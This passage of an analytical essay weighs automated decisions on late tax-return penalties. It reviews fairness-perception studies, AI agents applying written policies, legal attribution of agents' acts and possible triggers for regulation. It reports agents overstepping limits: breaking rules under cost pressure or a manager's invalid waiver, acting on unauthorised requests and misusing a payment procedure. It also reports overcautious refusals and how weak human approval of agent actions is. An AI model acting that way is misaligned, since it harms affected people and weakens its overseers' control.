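Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer at hiring and evaluation because it has no favourites, but many respondents said that an algorithm lacks intuition, picks out keywords and cannot judge tone of voice. For the two mechanical tasks, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People tended to call the manager's decisions fair because managers have authority, and the algorithm's because it follows the same rules for everyone.

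Lee describes the mechanical decisions as equally fair, but only about 28 people rated each version. Judging by the standard errors, the true gap for maintenance checks could be anywhere from 0.3 points in the algorithm's favour to 0.9 in the manager's. The experiment is good evidence that the gap is smaller for mechanical tasks, but not that it disappears.

Respondents rated the café badly whether a person or an algorithm decided, mostly because they thought it unfair to call in a worker with a few hours' notice. Someone who thinks it harsh to charge a hospital patient £100 would probably also object whoever made the decision. But a few respondents also complained that the algorithm could not take account of how far the worker had to travel or what plans he had made. Similarly, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found that people rated algorithms lower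 in personnel decisions because they thought algorithms reduced employees to numbers and ignored their circumstances.

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, tested whether the complexity of a task affected how 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees judged decisions by algorithms and managers. According to Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a simple decision might be setting an employee's daily expense allowance, and a complex one a performance appraisal. For simple decisions, the employees thought the procedure was fairer when an algorithm decided, and they saw algorithms as objective and managers as subjective. For complex decisions, they preferred a procedure that involved a manager, though it could seem fairer still if an algorithm helped the manager.

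Of the decisions tested in these experiments, an expense allowance is probably the closest to the £100 penalty, and people preferred the machine. However, the samples were small, and the respondents were office and customer service staff. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that, for personnel decisions, people on average gave algorithmic decisions lower ratings for fairness and trust.

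### Human and AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied courts rather than offices. In 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who either loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is refused bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The story described the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm, as highly competent. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in 2021, the gap was 0.58.

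The camera dispute depended on whether there was a smudge on the lens and whether it had discoloured the photographs. The gap was about 0.35 points, not reliably smaller than the gaps for bail and sentencing. It should have vanished if people accepted machines for every factual question. A smudge is harder to judge than a date, so this does not directly contradict Lee and Nagtegaal, but it does suggest that people accept machines only for quite simple tasks.

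The researchers also varied the procedure. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an easily understood decision raised them by 0.30. Neither effect clearly differed between human and AI judges. Together the two effects roughly equal the human judge's advantage, so people rated an AI judge who offered both about as highly as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both would still be rated higher.

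In the easily understood decisions, the decision-maker followed a flowchart, checking at each stage whether a criterion applied. People in the larger experiment still rated the AI about 0.6 points lower than a human judge who also followed a flowchart. So a gap can remain even when both appear to reason in the same way, at least for a decision as difficult as bail.

Chen and colleagues also asked what people believed about each judge. Doubts about the AI's accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, and a feeling that the defendant had been unable to voice his arguments for only 2%. These results count against the view that people mainly miss the dignity of being heard by another person. If they mainly doubt the machine's competence, proof that it works could change their minds. However, the calculation depends on strong assumptions, because the researchers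 could not assign beliefs at random. Someone who already thinks a procedure is unfair may conclude that it is also inaccurate.

### Reasons and brief reviews

People may care more about the explanation than about who gives it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 Germans letters refusing a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a place on a master's course. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others said the decision was fully automated. The automated decisions scored about 0.4 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7.

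Reasons that addressed the individual case made a bigger difference. For example, a mother might be told that her chosen daycare centres had no places, rather than given a general statement about capacity. Such reasons raised ratings by roughly 0.8 points for human decisions and by more than one point for automated ones. The gap between the two fell to about 0.2 points, and for refugee transfers and university places it was no longer statistically significant. A program that only compares dates could easily supply a reason of this kind by showing the taxpayer when her return arrived and when it was due.

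Ratings also rose when the reason given contained nothing the recipient could check or challenge. A sentence saying only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations raised ratings by 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones.

A token human reviewer seems to have a similar effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges, algorithms, and human judges who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Overall, adding the human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap, even when the judge barely examined the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated decisions by a human and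 an AI together much like human ones.

Courts and regulators have tried to distinguish real human involvement from rubber-stamping, but the participants gave a brief review as much credit as a thorough one. This is a serious problem for using public opinion to set the standard of review. An arrangement like Cigna's bulk denials might reassure people who knew only that a doctor had signed them.

### Job seekers in 2026

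Most of these studies asked people to judge what happened to somebody else. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which system they would want to judge their own application (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). Each made eight choices between two imaginary systems. The researchers varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could appeal, ask for a human from the start or get an explanation.

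| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

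People valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value such procedures partly for their own sake, because people who wanted appeals only to correct mistakes should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes.

This weakens the accuracy explanation from the robot court experiments. The job seekers were told the error rate, so they did not have to guess it from who was deciding, yet they still strongly preferred a human. But they may not have believed the figures, or may have assumed an appeal would rarely succeed. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the results cannot show how people would feel about a program that almost never gets a date wrong.

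Familiarity with AI has not removed the general preference for human decision-makers. Wang and colleagues cite surveys showing that the share of American organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Job seekers in 2026 still gave human involvement great weight. It is less certain whether people still make an exception for mechanical tasks, because the newer experiments concern hiring, bail, sentencing and arbitration. The evidence on very simple decisions still comes mainly from the small studies by Lee and Nagtegaal.

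### Differences between respondents

The gap was around half a point both among Americans judging courts and among Germans judging public authorities, though this comparison is rough because the cases and questions differed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that perceived fairness depends heavily on the field, the task and the stakes. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier studies in which people preferred automation for some decisions about traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions.

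Differences within a country can matter too. In the 2026 experiments on judges, adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely for White and for conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. A court that relied on the average would overlook that Black liberals remained less satisfied.

The robot court stories and the German letters all ended badly for the person concerned, so they cannot show how people react to favourable decisions. *When AI is Fairer Than Humans* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,880 Americans in which self-interest affected how fair a decision seemed, but less when an AI made it. If that pattern holds, humans' advantage in perceived fairness should be smaller among people who lose out. Some other experiments have found that an unfavourable decision seems fairer from an AI than from a person, so the evidence on unfavourable decisions is mixed.

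In Germany, people who had dealt with the kind of decision in question rated it slightly fairer, by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, whether a human or a machine made it. People who apply for daycare or a university place may differ from others in other ways, so experience may not be the cause. The American job seekers were closer to the real situation than most respondents, but none of them lost a job by choosing the wrong system.

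### What public acceptance can justify

Arguments based on public acceptance usually concern compliance with the law. People are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair, so automated decisions may lead to more disobedience if people distrust machines. *Fair governance with humans and machines* adds that a democratic government should in some way respond to the procedures its citizens prefer.

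The link with compliance is plausible, but most of the research supporting it concerns human decision-makers. The experiments on machines mainly recorded ratings and hypothetical choices, and it is unclear whether a half-point difference on a seven-point scale would lead anyone to refuse to pay a fine. A tax authority could test this by randomly assigning late returns to clerks or a program, stating on each notice which one handled the return, and comparing how many people paid or appealed.

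Even if compliance did fall, a human decision-maker would be only one possible remedy. In Germany, giving specific reasons raised ratings more than replacing the machine with a person did, and it would probably cost less. The democratic argument is better, because voters may reasonably want to pay for officials they can talk to, just as they may want longer opening hours, without having to prove that officials make fewer mistakes. This supports giving people access to a person, but it doesn't show that an automated decision wrongs anyone.

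People's acceptance of a decision-maker is also weak evidence of its accuracy. In the job experiment, people valued having a human decision-maker about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An employer who satisfied that preference by using a human with the higher error rate would turn away 20 more of every 100 qualified applicants. Chen and colleagues treat perceived fairness as a reason for human judges, but "not necessarily a decisive one".

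A decision that people consider fair can still violate someone's legal rights. Even if 95% of the public thought a £100 penalty was fair, a taxpayer with a reasonable excuse would not owe it. A Robodebt letter might have seemed fairer to its recipient if it had included a detailed calculation and an official's signature, but the debt would have been just as false.

Public opinion gives some support to the German, Dutch and Finnish laws that let programs make decisions where the law leaves little or no choice. People seem fairly comfortable with machines that calculate allowances or follow a maintenance schedule. But respondents were reacting to how much human skill a task seemed to need, whereas lawyers ask how much choice the law leaves. These differ when the decision is whether someone has a reasonable excuse, which is a bound decision but looks more like Lee's hiring task than her maintenance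 schedule. German law is closer to the public's view because it also excludes from automation some bound decisions that need judgment.

The public's view may also change faster than the law. Lee's division of tasks reflected what people in 2016 thought computers were good at, and several respondents rejected the algorithm because they believed it could not understand a conversation. People who now use language models every day may no longer believe that, but deciding whether to accept an excuse for a late tax return will take as much judgment as it did before.

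## AI agents that apply written policies

Like a clerk, an AI agent with HMRC's staff manual can read the whole tax return, while a date check can use only the conditions people wrote for it. The agent might find the taxpayer's line about the hospital, treat appendicitis as a reasonable excuse and cancel her £100 penalty. Like the date check, it could also process a million other returns in the same way. But nobody can tell from the manual alone what the agent will do, because the result also depends on how a language model interprets it. Researchers have used everyday questions, mock court cases and simulated office work to test how language models interpret rules.

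### Flour for a cent over the limit

Suppose a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and to pay no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports that 92.3% of the people given this case in the United States said they would buy the flour. The 13 language models in the study, which included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, mostly refused.

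The researchers used ten situations and varied how far each case broke the rule. The 303 human participants were more lenient about small violations. For example, 90.6% refused to approve a delivery 15 miles outside a delivery area, but 59.6% approved one that was 0.01 miles outside it. The models' answers changed much less with the size of the violation. Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. In one case, GPT-4o was told to judge by consequences and refused to buy flour because a friend might be upset.

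Further training worked better. After GPT-4o was trained on 50 people's answers and explanations, its refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 15.9 percentage points, down from 42.6. Training on one situation also brought its answers in unrelated situations closer to people's.

An official should not always do what most people would do. In one scenario, 79.1% of participants approved welfare benefits for a family whose income was a dollar over the limit. A clerk with no power to make exceptions would break the law by doing this, so the models that refused were correct for a clerk in that position. If the law gave the clerk a choice, refusing every such family without considering its circumstances would fetter the clerk's discretion. An AI agent deciding welfare claims therefore has to work out whether the law allows discretion, and training it on popular answers would not teach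 it to do that.

### Following the law more closely than judges

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used to test federal judges, running each of the four versions of the case 25 times. When the defendant was sympathetic but an earlier ruling supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the judges. Overall, the earlier ruling influenced the model but sympathy did not, much like the law students who had done the same exercise. The model may also have been biased toward upholding convictions, since it seemed inclined to do so even when the earlier ruling supported reversal.

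GPT-5, a newer model, was stricter still. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested it on a more ordinary case, in which a passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm, such as pain and disfigurement, in a car accident. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions, a firm rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a looser test pointed to whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the one where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so in all of its own runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case were right 52% of the time.

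The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. The looser test arguably also gave them room to avoid it, so some of what the experiment counted as errors may have been lawful judgment. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked in a lecture whether anyone would want law students as judges. That is a fair worry about courts, but less of one about clerks, whose employers usually want them to follow the rule.

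The 200 runs also all came from GPT-5, so they measure that model's consistency and cannot be compared directly with 200 different judges. Consistency is still the relevant measure for an authority that plans to use one model for everyone.

Models also tend to refuse when users ask for help breaking rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of recent models, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The requests concerned rules that were seriously defective, such as unjust rules or rules imposed by a body without authority, and rules with a good case for an exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule, but they usually still declined to help. The study excluded requests for help with a complaint or appeal, which a model might have handled differently. Refusing to help someone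 evade a rule also differs from refusing to grant an exception that the rule's owner would allow.

### Breaking the manual at work

These tests give the model one clear question. Agents at work have to find the relevant rule themselves and remember it while doing something else, and they often fail. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) has 65 tasks set in imaginary companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for departing staff. Three people need interviews, so the agent fails unless the calendar goes from 283 events to exactly 286.

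The best of the 30 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading scores, so agents often did most of the job but broke a rule. Some ran a check the handbook required and then acted against its result. Others followed a plausible emailed request from someone the handbook did not authorize to make it.

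Pressure from its surroundings can lead an AI agent to break a written rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to choose a supplier of printer toner. The law in the test required a supplier with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of these charged $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier without one. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models. Most models always complied when the instructions simply stated the requirement. When the instructions added that a violation might lead to a $2,400 fine but that an audit was unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while five other models still complied every time. Models also broke the rule when a manager gave permission, although a manager cannot waive a state regulation.

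Companies can download and adapt most of these 12 models, so the strongest models may do better. But leading models also had trouble with the handbook tests.

Whether an agent follows a rule can also depend on where the rule appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma 4 12B, that had to pay out a research grant. The payment had only one of the two signatures it needed. When the user stated the rule, the model refused to pay even after six reminders to finish the task. When the rule appeared only in an internal document, the model paid after the second reminder, using a procedure meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. This is one example from one small model, but it matters for a tax agent because a staff manual is an internal document.

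An AI agent can read a written policy and still break it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care for patients. The agents read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs but still often broke it, for instance by scheduling care without the patient's permission.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested 16 models as shopping agents that had to judge when to buy something and when to ask first. A policy written for the particular user reduced unauthorised purchases in every model, partly because the models asked for confirmation in 32% of cases instead of 4%. They also became too cautious, and failed more often to make purchases they were allowed to make (36%, up from 15%).

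Models from 2026 are therefore still rigid when someone asks them a clear question about a rule. In longer tasks, the more common problem is that an agent makes an exception nobody authorised. A tax authority could have both problems if its agent refused to cancel the penalty of a patient who admitted that she had no excuse listed in the manual, but cancelled the penalty of someone who claimed that a supervisor had already approved the cancellation.

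### Judging what is reasonable

A tax agent would also need to recognise a genuine exception. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can apply policies they have just been given, found that when rules had exceptions, most models' errors shifted to those exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, missing context that ruled it out. An agent making this mistake might see the word "hospital" and excuse both the taxpayer with appendicitis and the man in HMRC's example who had months to prepare for his hip operation.

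*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that language models track people's judgments of what is reasonable fairly well, but that their answers vary far less than people's. Suppose 2,000 late filers had an operation that the hospital moved forward at short notice, and 60% of clerks would excuse them. Clerks would let off about 1,200 and charge 800. An agent that always judged such cases the same way would either let off or charge all 2,000. It would avoid the unfairness of treating similar people differently, but a slight difference in how the model interpreted the manual could change the result for all of them.

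Language models also match the public's judgments more easily than those of experienced staff. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked language models to decide which homeless people should get help first. The models' decisions were inconsistent unless they were given explicit information about risk, and matched caseworkers' real decisions poorly. The models are now more than a year old, and the caseworkers may have made mistakes too. Still, the result suggests that staff may use local knowledge that their written procedures leave out.

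### Whose act is it?

If an AI agent wrongly issues a penalty or promises a refund, private law usually treats that as the act of the company that used the agent, just as it would if a clerk had made the mistake.

An early example is the US appeals court ruling *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Bockhorst* (1972). A driver let his car insurance lapse, had an accident and then paid the overdue premium. State Farm's computer renewed his policy from a date before the accident. The company tried to avoid paying by blaming the computer. The court held the company responsible, reasoning that a computer follows its programmers' directions, so people are at fault when it doesn't think as a person would.

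American legislation later confirmed that two programs can make a contract with each other. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows this "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A federal act of 2000 also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. In *Pintarich*, most of the Australian judges took the opposite approach to a letter from the tax office, because nobody at the office had reached the decision expressed in the letter.

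In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave about a written policy. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal saw no basis for this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

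UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

Attributing knowledge is harder than attributing an act. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a fault that cut off market data on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Under the law of mistake, the contracts might have been void if B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken about the price. But no human at B2C2 was watching when the program made the trades.

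The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. He had included the extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out, and they did not think he had set out to exploit a mistake. B2C2 therefore won its claim that Quoine had broken their contract. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. On his approach, B2C2 should not keep a windfall from its program that a human trader could not have kept.

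### Output that nobody predicted

These rules were easiest to apply when a program did only what someone had told it to. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so the court could look to its author. If a language model had chosen the price, there would have been no such author. One company would have trained the model, another would have given it instructions, and possibly nobody at either would have expected the price.

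Unpredictable output weakens the reasoning in *State Farm* more than it weakens the result. An AI agent's mistake may not be traceable to a particular human error, but a company still chose to use the agent. Private law already holds employers liable for much of what their employees do, including things nobody could have predicted. Because its output can be unpredictable, an agent resembles a clerk more than an automated date check does.

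Rules that depend on knowledge are harder to apply to AI agents. Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. If a purchasing clerk had written the same reasoning, a court would probably treat his employer as knowing about the violation. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, a court might treat the company as not knowing, because the people who set up the agent did not expect it to break the rule. This would reward companies for never reading their agents' records. Lord Mance's test would avoid this problem, but it requires a court to imagine that a trader had been present.

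Under a separate provision of UNCITRAL's model law, the other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that the manager has approved a price of £1 for a £1,000 laptop, and the agent agrees. The customer knows the shop did not expect this, so he could not hold the shop to the price. Moffatt, by contrast, had no reason to doubt what the chatbot told him about the fare.

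It is hard to decide what the user of an agent could have expected. A shop that knows its agent makes mistakes can expect mistakes in general without expecting this one. If that general knowledge counts as expecting the mistake, the provision will hardly ever help the shop; otherwise, a shop may be better protected the less predictable its agent is.

### What regulators have said about agents

Data protection authorities have mostly applied their existing rules. Spain's authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents in February 2026, which PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* describes as a framework, not an enforcement ruling. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, an activity that uses an agent falls under Article 22 of the GDPR only if it meets the article's usual conditions. Inside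 Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* adds that what an agent does with personal data remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys the agent.

France's CNIL has also said that Article 22 applies to agents, citing the SCHUFA judgment. According to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI*, Britain's ICO says that agents have no legal personality and warns that rapid automation of complex tasks may trigger the duties on automated decisions.

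When an AI agent takes several actions, it can be unclear which one is the decision. A tax agent might search a database, summarise a letter, ask for evidence and cancel a penalty within a minute. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* reports that the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, warns that organisations must also assess actions that affect people indirectly, and must take particular care over irreversible ones such as deleting data or sending messages. If a taxpayer's letter mentions appendicitis, the agent's summary leaves it out and a clerk then refuses to cancel the penalty, the summary has affected the taxpayer even though a person made the final decision.

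The AEPD also recommends a "rule of 2", under which an agent should not normally combine three risk factors. In the version Meta published in 2025, these are handling input from untrusted sources, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads taxpayers' explanations, opens their records and cancels penalties has all three, so under Meta's version it would need supervision, such as a person's approval. The date check has access to private data and can send a penalty, but taxpayers cannot change its result by giving it an explanation.

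Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* points out that an organisation assessing risks in advance may not know exactly what it will do with personal data if it leaves those details to the agent. The organisation may therefore have to limit the agent to actions it has already assessed.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Requiring a person's approval can be a weak safeguard, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of an agent that writes and runs computer code approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Since most requests were probably safe, that rate alone does not prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking before running certain kinds of command.

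Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than programmers on real projects. Anthropic was also using the results to justify making the automated check the default. Still, the decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had called "approval fatigue", and automation bias may have added to it.

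The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't mean they are good at spotting danger, but it does suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial choices than to many small ones. A tax authority would probably get more from a clerk who decided whether to accept an excuse than from one who approved every search and letter.

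### Four possible triggers for regulation

A regulator has to choose which fact triggers extra duties. The trigger could be the absence of a human, the amount of discretion the decision-maker has, the number of people affected or the lack of recourse. The table applies these triggers to the late return. Discretion here includes judging what is reasonable, although lawyers would call such a judgment a bound decision.

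| Trigger | Clerk working by hand | Date check | Agent that judges excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human involved | Not met | Met | Met |
| Discretion held | Met if he judges excuses | Not met | Met |
| Many people affected | Met if all clerks follow one manual | Met | Met |
| No recourse | Met if the office ignores letters | Met if nobody can correct the penalty | Met if nobody can correct the penalty |

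Article 22 uses the absence of a human as its trigger, which is fairly easy to understand. However, this trigger puts the same duties on a program that compares two dates as on an agent that decides whether an illness was serious enough. It also rewards nominal human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human reviewers did, but only the reviewers could count as human involvement. The trigger also does not protect a taxpayer whose clerk follows a bad manual.

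Regulation triggered by discretion would cover the agent but not the date check, much as German law does and as recital 12 of the AI Act does for the definition of AI. Applied consistently, it would also cover clerks who judge excuses, and public law already gives them duties that it does not give to someone comparing dates. The main objection is that an agent may use discretion that nobody gave it. Even if the manual allows only a supervisor to cancel a penalty, the agent may cancel one because a taxpayer's message sounds official. A regulator would therefore have to look at what the agent is able to do, as well as what the manual allows. The trigger would also miss a date check that wrongly penalised 10,000 hospital patients, because the check exercised no judgment.

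A regulator could require testing before any single set of instructions decides more than, say, 100,000 cases a year. This would cover the date check, the agent and a manual that every clerk has to follow, so it would catch a missing exception for hospital stays in all three. But it would not cover a small council whose agent wrongly cut off 50 people's benefits, even though each of them would be harmed as much as if thousands had been affected. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count cases per council or per model. If 20 councils each make 10,000 decisions a year with the same model, none would reach the limit, although all of them may make the same mistake.

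Under a test based on **availability of recourse**, the extra duties would apply unless the taxpayer could quickly and cheaply reach someone with the power to correct the result. An automated date check with a good appeals process would face fewer restrictions than an office whose clerks threw letters away. This test comes closest to treating the clerk and the machine alike, and it addresses the taxpayer's actual complaint. But it depends on people using their right to appeal. If a program wrongly penalised 10,000 people and 30% of them appealed successfully, the other 7,000 would still pay, including some of the most ill. An authority might also use a good appeals process as an excuse for careless first decisions, leaving taxpayers to do the checking. An agent could reduce this problem by asking for a discharge letter before charging anyone a penalty.

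A regulator could also use different triggers for different duties. It could require recourse for every penalty, testing for instructions that cover many people, and a human decision only when an agent proposes to reject an excuse. If 20,000 late filers gave excuses and the agent accepted 80% of the excuses, clerks would have to read 4,000 cases. But nobody would look at the 16,000 accepted cases, and people would soon learn which words get an excuse accepted, so the authority would also need to check a sample of the accepted cases.
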